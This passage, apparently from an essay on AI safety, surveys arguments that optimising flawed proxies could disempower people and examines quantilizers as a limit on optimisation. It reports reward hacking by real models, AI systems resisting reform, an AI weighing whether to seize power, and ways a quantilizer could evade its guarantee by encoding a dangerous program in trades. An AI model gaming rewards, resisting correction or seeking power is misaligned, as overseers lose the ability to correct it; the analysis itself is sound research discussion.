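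The table gives the differences in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents, or to the reader's own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
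| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

So users judged the algorithm barely better than newest-first order overall, and worse for political tweets. Milli and colleagues didn't record what the participants clicked, so the evidence on engagement comes from Twitter's internal experiments, in which people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than without it.

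Ranking posts by what people say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by how much that person had said they wanted to see them. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same. What users say they want is therefore also a proxy if the goal is for social media to help people with different politics understand each other.

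The audit is good evidence that a very large product was optimising for something its users didn't especially want, but much weaker evidence of lasting damage. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they rated each tweet straight after reading it. A separate experiment by Guess and colleagues changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on political hostility after two weeks to three months. It couldn't detect slower effects, such as writers learning to write angrier posts because those spread further.

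The optimisation here is mild. An algorithm that picks ten tweets from a thousand candidates applies less than seven bits of selection by the rarity measure, and Twitter users could choose a newest-first timeline instead. But the algorithm repeats this selection for every user on every visit, and companies have kept using such algorithms for years after the complaints began. Engagement remains the main target across the industry, partly because platforms rarely find out what users would say they want.

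### Getting what you measure

The best-known account of how such failures could add up to a catastrophe is the first part of *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano points out that a campaigner who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error is little help to a friend who wants Bob to work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants, because the friend can't quickly measure whether it worked. He sees the same difference between lowering reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live good lives.

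His argument from there has roughly five steps:

1. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so people get better at reaching easily measured goals much faster than at reaching the others.
2. Institutions follow the measures. Companies use AI to raise profits, police forces use it to reduce complaints, and legislators use it to look as if they are solving problems.
3. The measures come apart from what people wanted. Companies end up making money by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces hide their failures.
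4. People notice and respond with better measures and new restrictions. As the system grows more complex, this repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so they hand it to AI that also learns by trial and error, and which therefore needs an easily measured target of its own.
5. Eventually any large reform threatens the targets of a great many AI systems, which work against it. People can no longer change course.

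The first three steps describe worse versions of things that already happen, and the argument depends mostly on the fourth. When an update made GPT-4o flatter people, OpenAI's staff looked at the evidence, decided that the approval ratings were misleading, and withdrew the update. If OpenAI had left that decision to a system trained to raise approval ratings, the update would probably have stayed.

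Christiano doesn't expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He thinks people really will get richer for a while, and countries that hold back will fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and AIs that didn't want the change reversed would be doing almost everything.

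This scenario doesn't require anyone to die. It counts as a catastrophe only if people permanently lose most of their influence over the future, and the essay gives little explanation of why the loss would be permanent. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) proposes five mechanisms that could make it so. Competition puts anyone who stops alone at a disadvantage. People who profit from the bad measures fight regulation. It may be unclear whether things are getting worse, since everything people measure will be improving. Society may become unable to function without the AI systems, and the systems themselves may resist being changed.

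Clarke relies on the last two, dependence and resistance, to explain why the loss would be permanent. Resistance brings back something close to the adversarial AI that this story was meant to avoid. Dependence doesn't, but people can depend on a technology and still fix its faults. YouTube first tuned its recommendations to clicks, and later changed them to take account of viewer feedback while keeping the site open.

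Clarke's historical comparison has a similar weakness. When the British colonised New Zealand, each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made many Māori better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. This is a good example of people giving up control through a series of sensible decisions, but the Māori were dealing with a powerful group that had its own aims, whereas a badly chosen measure has no aims.

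### When nobody needs people any more

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a different reason why people might lose the ability to correct course. They argue that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well partly because people control them deliberately, through votes and purchases, and partly because these systems depend on people. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat their people. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

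If AI takes over the work, those limits weaken. So does deliberate control, because people with no wages have little to spend and nothing to gain by going on strike. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby governments to allow it. A government could tax those companies to support its citizens, but they would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

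Kulveit and colleagues say this could happen even if every AI system did what it was told and none sought power. How capable the AI has to be varies a great deal from step to step:

| Step | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| People stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace | Nothing yet, if the expectation is strong enough |
| Firms and governments adopt AI because their rivals have | Some tasks more cheaply or quickly than people |
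| Wages, and taxes on wages, cease to matter much | Nearly all work, at least as well as people |
| Rulers no longer depend on soldiers, police and officials | Security and administration with hardly any staff |
| Ideas that harm people keep spreading anyway | Create ideas and pass them on without human help |

The first two steps require only the sort of AI that already exists. The other three, which remove people's leverage, require AI that can replace people almost completely in the relevant work. So the argument doesn't depend on a single powerful agent, but it still requires very powerful AI.

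*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a detailed reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power. It argues that shareholders would still receive income after wages disappeared, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have strong reasons not to let competition strip them of power, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if that was about to happen. The reply's rough guess is that the disempowerment of all humans, with AI that does what its developers intend, is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

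A world run by a few hundred people would be terrible for nearly everyone else, but it wouldn't be perverse instantiation if those people were getting what they had asked for.

### People have always lived with bad measures

The main objection to both stories is that bad measures are nothing new, and people revise them. In the early days of computing, the mathematician George Dantzig used a new optimisation method to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, and when he took vinegar off the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. Computers went on to transform the world without people having to accept results like these.

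Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of the objection. He argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that worsens human decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, as if people would do nothing in response. Workers have resisted new technology before. Textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

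Jedlička is right that people will resist, but resistance does not necessarily correct the problem. He says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives, and he does not predict that things will go well.

Defenders of the argument can answer that three things would be different this time. One is speed. If firms that hand their decisions to AI start with 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows by 5% a year, they will have half the market after about 94 years, which gives several generations of regulators time to respond. At 50% a year it takes about 11 years. Each year's advantage can be modest in both cases, but competition keeps favouring the firms that hand their decisions to AI.

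Another is dependence. Dantzig could throw away the computer's menu because he still knew how to eat without it. A hospital or tax office that had run on AI for 20 years might have nobody left who could do the work by hand.

The third is who does the revising. Dantzig read the menu himself, and he would have had to drink the vinegar. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) call the ability to evolve and adapt the "real superpower" of institutions such as universities and the free press, and connect it with transparency, accountability and people who feel able to challenge the way things are done. If AI replaces those people, an institution may keep its rules but lose the members who would have noticed that the rules no longer worked.

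In response to the point about speed, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reasonably argues that people can study a gradual problem as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them respond. The quality of that help depends on whether the AI is trying to solve the problem or only to produce advice that people approve of. GPT-4o's flattery is a small example of how the two can differ.

### Scale and the loss of correction

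Kovarik and colleagues' argument relies on the agent's strength. An argument for catastrophe from mild optimisation has to assume instead that the optimisation affects enormous numbers of people and that people lose the ability to correct it.

The premise about scale is well supported, since a change to one reward signal can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. But scale alone does not make a harm irreversible. If every user of a chatbot becomes slightly too sure of their own opinions, the total harm may be very large, but people can still recover from it.

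The argument for catastrophe therefore depends almost entirely on people losing the ability to correct these systems, and there is little direct evidence of that so far. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days and dealt with the goblins over several months. Engagement ranking has lasted much longer, but the companies that use it could change it quickly and prefer not to. That supports the idea that bad measures survive when somebody profits from them, but it doesn't show that anyone has tried to remove one and no longer could.

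It is also unclear what early evidence of such a loss would look like. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on how much people use AI don't separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may be getting far more of what she wants done, or may have stopped understanding her own product, and the usage figures would be the same.

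## A person who wants his brother to be happy: do trained minds optimise that hard?

We could gradually lose control through bad measures even if no AI searched hard for anything. But Bostrom's argument requires an AI that treats its objective as a score and searches hard for whatever scores highest. The AI researcher Alex Turner doubts that trained minds work this way, and he offers his own family as a counterexample.

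Turner wants his brother to have a good life by his brother's own standards, though his idea of such a life is surely imperfect. If hard optimisation ruins everything an imperfect goal leaves out, a vastly more intelligent Turner should end up giving his brother a life his brother would hate. Turner thinks this is plainly false, because he can imagine the choices he would face and knows he wouldn't choose that life for his brother. He also expects that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still hold a lot that Turner values, whatever else was wrong with it. He argued in 2022 that either people care about each other perfectly, or his brother would create a worthless future, or the argument about hard optimisation is wrong.

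### Caring without keeping score

The argument does hold for one way of making decisions, which is to estimate the value of every option and take the one rated highest. Suppose a raffle winner chooses this way between a book worth 10 to him and a number of widgets worth 1 each. His estimates are right on average, but his errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. He ends up with a widget 13% of the time when there are 10 widgets, 68% when there are 100, and more than 99% when there are 1,000, because more widgets give him more chances to overrate one badly.

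Turner agrees that he might do terrible things to his brother if he rated a trillion plans and carried out the top one. He already knows that this is a bad way to decide, so he wouldn't use it. Someone planning a brother's birthday thinks of a few things the brother enjoys and picks one. Affection influences which plans come to mind and rules out cruel ones, but the planner doesn't try to maximise it. If a friend suggested drugging the brother so that he would report perfect happiness, a maximiser of reported happiness would accept, but the planner would refuse because the plan involves drugging his brother.

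The example shows that an imperfect motive need not be disastrous in a mind that doesn't maximise. It is weaker evidence about a much more intelligent version of Turner, because it rests on introspection and covers only the changes he can foresee. Turner later called his own presentation somewhat confused. The example also doesn't explain how to build an AI that cares in this way. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, but says that how to write code that would give them good motives is an unsolved problem.

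### What reward does to a model

Turner makes a related claim about training, that reward is not the optimisation target. Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot becomes disposed to tidy up, but nothing has strengthened any interest in the button. If it now wants rubbish in bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because rewarding itself for pressing would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of tidying.

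Selecting the models that earn the most reward doesn't guarantee that they want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting things like food and sex.

Other researchers doubt that the claim applies widely. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise for reward. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers a hypothetical brain-like AI whose learning keeps moving its motives closer to whatever predicts reward. Its motives may eventually fit the reward so closely that the AI exploits every error in it, for instance by forcing people to give it good feedback.

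Turner has become less confident. His robot starts out knowing nothing about reward, but a language model has read about reward before it is ever trained with one, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has. He still distinguishes cheating on a task from wanting reward for its own sake. An agent that copies the expected answers into its program has cheated, but it might not choose a high score over actually finishing the task. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The finding that o3 increasingly favoured whatever its grader rewards is some evidence against him, though it doesn't show that o3 wants reward for its own sake.

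His claim is about what a model searches for and doesn't settle how hard it searches. Even if he is right, a robot that wants rubbish in bins might search very hard for ways to get more of it there.

### How goal-directed is a thermostat?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, separates several meanings of "goal-directed". A maximiser, at one extreme, has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, so even goals that look compatible can conflict. For example, everything could in principle be both red and a cube, but an agent that wants redness and an agent that wants cubes may still fight over energy.

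Perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can do, so Grace calls all real goal-seekers "pseudo-agents". A thermostat is a very weak one. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows, and one much closer to a maximiser might build a mining empire to pay for keeping the room at 68 degrees. She also imagines a machine made of a huge number of fixed reactions, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to do so.

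Buyers may prefer AI systems that optimise fairly mildly. If maximisers tend to wreck whatever their owners forgot to mention, owners have a reason to avoid them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace concedes that buyers will probably still choose more agency than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

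She also questions how close an AI's values have to be to ours. People's values differ, and one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. A range of values is therefore acceptable, and an AI's values only have to fall within it. Limited training data pushes an AI's values away from the target, and training might accidentally produce an AI that only pretends to share the goal. But if developers avoid producing an AI that pretends, she sees no reason to expect its values to be far from the target.

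Yudkowsky argued that value is "fragile", because if a single component such as boredom were left out, the best future by the remaining values could be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators hardly ever leave it out. People forget components when they write a list from memory, whereas a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind.

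This is a good point about learning, but an image generator produces typical faces, and nobody uses it to search for the face with the highest score. Carlsmith draws the same distinction with cats in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. A classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs, but the image it rates as most cat-like may be bizarre. Grace's two objections therefore depend on each other, since small errors in values are much safer in a system that doesn't maximise.

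### Would other people's values be worthless too?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether slightly wrong values must lead to worthless results under extreme optimisation. The usual argument that they must is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Once the search goes far enough beyond familiar situations, the best outcome by one set of values is no better than a random outcome when judged by the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing. Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two sets of values diverge.

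The reasoning also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of blissful experiences in a simulation, which Yudkowsky counts among the ways to lose everything of value. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure would each fill the universe with something the other considers nearly worthless. Even reading a book might change someone's values enough to make them a danger to their earlier self. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. He still thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would.

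Carlsmith concludes that much of the problem comes from imagining any agent with unlimited power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions stop any one of them from remaking the world. But a balance of power among AIs wouldn't help people who had no power themselves.

Some imperfect values are much less fragile, and a little kindness could be enough if it has diminishing returns. Imagine an AI that gives 1% of its weight to what people want and 99% to something else, and divides all resources between the two. If both parts have logarithmic value, like food and water on the island described earlier, people get 1% of the resources, which could be an enormous amount. If the AI instead adds up weighted quantities, people get nothing.

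Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference it had about humans (*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). People want to preserve nature, but given the power, they might remove the larvae that eat living animals from the inside. An AI that wanted to preserve people might want to change them too. This is a reasonable worry about an AI that cares about having humans around, but less so about one that cares about what a particular person wants, as Turner does.

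### Refusing power instead of sharing values

Carlsmith's later work avoids much of this dispute. He accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous, and says that developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, rather than AIs whose goals they would have to trust under that much optimisation. Such refusals work like a filter on actions. An honest person rejects an action if it is a lie, but doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world. Two people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases of honesty and both be trustworthy in practice.

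Whether an AI refuses depends on how much it wants what power would bring, how averse it is to taking it, how much it fears failure, and how satisfied it is with the alternative. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that an AI values success at 100, failure at −50 and the alternative at 0, and that its aversion to the act subtracts 30 either way. If its chance of success is 20%, trying is worth

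0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 − 30 = −50

and it refuses. If its chance is 90%, trying is worth 55 and it goes ahead. The same motives are safe below a chance of about 53% and dangerous above it, so limits on what the AI can do make imperfect motives easier to live with.

Carlsmith sees two main weaknesses in relying on rules. An AI that strongly wants a result may find a harmful route that its rules don't forbid, like the robot in the chalk circle. Rules also need the right weight, because weak ones give way under pressure and very strong ones can make the AI too cautious to be useful. A commenter on the essay adds that training mostly rewards results, so an AI may plan mainly for results while its scruples remain superficial.

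### Could loose values become strict goals?

Soares expects the first powerful minds to be a tangle of parts with no clear goal. But he thinks their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve the conflicts between those parts, which directly challenges Turner's example. By a standard argument, agents have a reason to become more consistent. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, a trader can charge it a cent for each swap and return it to its original fruit three cents poorer.

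Grace replies that an agent that tries to repair such a cycle may end up as inconsistent as before. Carlsmith adds that the size of the loss matters. People get further in life through charm and energy than by making their preferences immune to clever traders, and the same may be true of an AI. An agent that refuses to lie can also have consistent preferences at every moment without maximising any fixed quantity over time. The pressure towards consistency may be real, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to turn an ordinary trained model into a maximiser.

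Competition could add to the pressure. If two firms are otherwise alike, the one whose AI exploits every profitable loophole may grow faster, and it may harm its customers or neighbours.

People may also seem safe only because they can't do very much. Turner imagines Yudkowsky answering that humans don't search hard enough to meet the worst cases. On the other side, Svarc's *Defending Alignment* gives the example of a father who needs some money and influence to look after his children, though it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Power is useful for most goals, but this alone doesn't determine how much of it an agent will seek or what it will sacrifice to get it. Svarc is right that the step to human extinction needs a further argument. Still, getting more power takes a father time and effort and brings him into conflict, so his restraint is poor evidence about an agent that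 can get power easily.

Of the reasons to expect ambitious AIs, the one Carlsmith takes most seriously is that developers will make them on purpose. A client who asks an AI to run a business for ten years wants it to keep going when its first plans fail. Carlsmith notes that ten years is still a limited period, that such an AI might pursue profit only because it was instructed to, and that other AIs, such as those monitoring for suspicious behaviour, can have short-term goals. But training an AI to persist rewards it for getting past obstacles, and a rule against seizing power is also an obstacle.

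### When training instils the wrong goal

According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that even if developers state exactly what they want, they could still fail, because many different drives can produce the same good behaviour in training. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compares this with the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat healthily. Once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos, the small mismatch between that taste and healthy eating became a large one.

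Yudkowsky and Turner both deny that training simply copies its objective into a model, but they disagree about what the model learns instead. Yudkowsky has said that the book relies little on the old fragility argument, because current methods are too crude to give a model values that are even nearly right. Turner's love for his brother is imperfect but recognisable, so it is an example of values that are nearly right, and it does little to answer this version of the argument.

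The 2025 version needs less optimisation than Bostrom's in one respect, because the AI doesn't have to be a perfectly consistent maximiser. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to have a complicated mixture of preferences, at least one of which is open-ended, so that it could always use a little more matter or energy. If an AI had 50 independent preferences and each had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one being open-ended would be 92%.

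Carlsmith objects that nobody has shown an AI would have so many different drives. An open-ended preference also has to outweigh all the AI's reasons not to take over, and Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that the AI would lose almost nothing by taking over. Their version of the argument therefore still assumes an AI whose own search is powerful enough to defeat all human resistance and that then uses the world's resources mainly for its own ends.

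### Are a capable model's mistakes consistent?

There is some experimental evidence on whether models fail by pursuing the wrong thing consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In these invented examples, the right answer is 0:

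| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 10 or −10, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 or 0, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 or −0.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers split the attempts at each question into shorter and longer ones, the errors in the longer attempts were again more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

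The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose slightly, and the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

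Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging 32 answers cuts its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 50% to about 3%. An agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an important exception for badly chosen training goals. They believe their own tasks had no serious flaws of that kind, and they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if the objective were flawed. The study is therefore evidence about goals nobody trained for, and it gives little reason to worry less about perverse instantiation.

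RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a share of the error doesn't show how dangerous a system is. The last model in the table is completely "incoherent", yet its answers are almost always close to correct, while a rock is perfectly coherent. He also points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that a small network's bias may come from inability rather than wrong goals. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, and promised revisions.

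The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, though its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long chains of reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look plausible, so the effect would come from the questions rather than the models. According to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure also lumps together failures with different causes and remedies. The researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, using models that are now well over a year old, and most of the tasks gave those models little opportunity to pursue their own goals.

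### What would tell the two pictures apart

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a defence of their own AI company, complain that its critics have no standard argument to respond to. Their title goes further and implies that no evidence could count against the critics. But the two pictures of a trained mind do predict different behaviour:

| Situation | A mind close to a maximiser | A mind with loosely held values |
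|---|---|---|
| It has many more plans to consider | Picks stranger plans that score higher | Keeps picking ordinary plans |
| It repeats a task many times | Reaches the same unwanted result by different routes | Makes mistakes of many kinds |
| It comes across spare resources | Collects them for its goal | Mostly ignores them |
| It notices a conflict between its aims | Settles it in favour of one goal | Deals with each case as it comes |

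Turner says he would accept that his claim about reward was wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal.

Evidence from today's agents is mixed. The ones that attacked Hugging Face went far beyond their tasks to raise their scores, but their activity died down as their runs ended. In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal. Most misbehaving models were trying to finish a task or serve some other easily recognisable aim.

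A more direct test could use a task like Turner's. Researchers could ask an AI to improve someone's life, tell it that a weekly questionnaire will measure the results, and then steadily give it more options and more time to search. Some options would raise the person's questionnaire scores without improving their life. An AI that maximised the scores would switch to those options once they scored highest, whereas an AI that cared as Turner does would keep rejecting them however many it found. The AI would have to believe the situation was real, because a maximiser that suspected a test would also have a reason to reject those options.

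## A proposal to limit how hard a system optimises

Nobody yet knows whether training tends to produce maximisers, but developers could try to build systems that optimise less. If the argument for catastrophe needs strong optimisation, a reliable limit on it should remove the danger. The best-known design of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper while at MIRI.

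A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by their proxy score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If *q* is 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions in the distribution. To approximate a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, a developer could generate 10,000 plans with a model that imitates people, score them all, and pick one at random from the best 100.

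### Why the harm is limited

Write *p*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, and *P*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/*q* so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

*P*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*

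Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Adding up over all actions gives

expected harm = Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The last sum is the expected harm from the trusted distribution, so a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as large. The proof assumes nothing else about the harm, so it also covers kinds of harm that nobody thought of.

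Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary actions is disastrous and *q* is 0.01. The chance of disaster is then at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1 in 100, and it reaches that only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. If the highest-scoring action is disastrous, a maximiser's chance of disaster is close to 1, however rare that action is among ordinary actions.

Choosing the best of 100 actions limits each action's probability as much as a 1 in 100 quantilizer does, but the quantilizer's choice beats 99.5% of ordinary actions on average, compared with 99.0% for the best of 100. Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit, because the best strategy is to raise the top-scoring actions to the limit first. A KL penalty limits only the average change in probability, so it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

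Taylor connects this with Goodhart's law in *Another view of quantilizers*. If the proxy overrates ordinary actions by at most *k* on average, it overrates the quantilizer's choice by at most *k*/*q* on average. This limit does not apply to a maximiser. A proxy that overrates a one-in-a-billion action by a million points is wrong by only 0.001 points on average, but the maximiser may choose that action.

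### What a quantilizer gives up

A larger *q* is safer but gets lower scores. In the table, the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1 action in 10,000 is disastrous. The scores are accurate except that they ignore disasters, each of which should lower the score by 1,000 points.

| *q* | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster | Guaranteed average after counting disasters |
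|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 | −7.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 10 | −97 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | Certain | −996 |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less to the score than the step before. Moving back from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the score by about a third and makes the worst case ten times less likely.

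The right *q* depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster subtracted 100,000 points, no row would guarantee a positive result, and Taylor's rule is then to do nothing. For a harm as large as extinction, the guarantee allows hardly any optimisation unless people are sure that ordinary actions almost never lead to it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three games with flawed proxies, using recordings of people playing as the trusted distribution. In one game, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards, but its proxy rewarded leaning forwards. Agents trained to maximise the proxies exploited them in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal. However, only the hopping-game quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation, and in the other two games the quantilizers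 did somewhat worse than imitation. A shortage of examples may partly explain this, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games. The results are decent evidence that quantilizers are safer than maximisers, but weak evidence that they are more useful than imitation.

### How the guarantee can fail

The trusted distribution must already be safe. If 1 in 100 ordinary actions is disastrous, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may cause a disaster every time. Records of past behaviour can show how often familiar actions end badly, but they show little about disasters that have never happened.

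A careless choice of distribution can make a quantilizer seek power. Alex Turner's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) finds that quantilizers that treat every option as equally likely tend to choose whatever leads to the larger set of options. For example, an agent might have 100 possible outcomes, one of which is being switched off and 99 of which require it to stay on. Averaged over every way of ranking the outcomes, it ends up switched off 1% of the time, whether it picks the best outcome, one of the top ten at random, or any outcome at random. Reducing the optimisation makes no difference because nearly all of the distribution consists of staying on. A distribution based on what people do could avoid this problem.

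Ordinary actions may also have large hidden benefits that offset their hidden harms. If half of these actions do a million points of hidden good and half do a million points of hidden harm, people break even on average, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might take only the harmful half. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result if hidden benefits have an upper limit but hidden harms have none. If hidden benefits are unlimited, either imitating or maximising gives a better guarantee, and if hidden harms are unlimited too, only exact imitation gives any guarantee. Carey doubts that a limit on hidden benefits is realistic for an AI with a fully general, autonomous task, and leaves open whether it is reasonable for narrower tasks.

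The risk grows over a long sequence of decisions. At 1% per decision, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions is 63%, compared with about 1% under the trusted distribution. The problem is worse when individually harmless actions cause harm in combination. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, each of which people take one time in ten. Under the trusted distribution, the whole plan would occur once in ten billion attempts, but an AI that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.1 could carry it out every time.

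Taylor gives the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its trusted distribution. If *q* is 0.5, the AI can always make whichever trade scores higher, which at most doubles the probability of that trade. But another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The AI could use its trades to write a program for a dangerous AI, even though no individual trade would be unusual.

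Applying the limit to whole plans restores the guarantee but greatly reduces the gain in score. With scores like those in the table, quantilizing ten independent decisions separately at 1% gives a total score of about 26.7, while choosing once from the top 1% of ten-step plans gives about 8.4. The gain per step keeps shrinking as plans get longer, so the method suits a single choice much better than an agent that works for weeks.

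A quantilizer might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI replies that it will avoid this if handing over to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That is a good answer where people almost never hand work to a maximiser. But if 1 in 1,000 of an engineer's ordinary actions is to run a powerful optimiser, and those actions score highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose one of them 10% of the time.

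### Good enough, or stopping early

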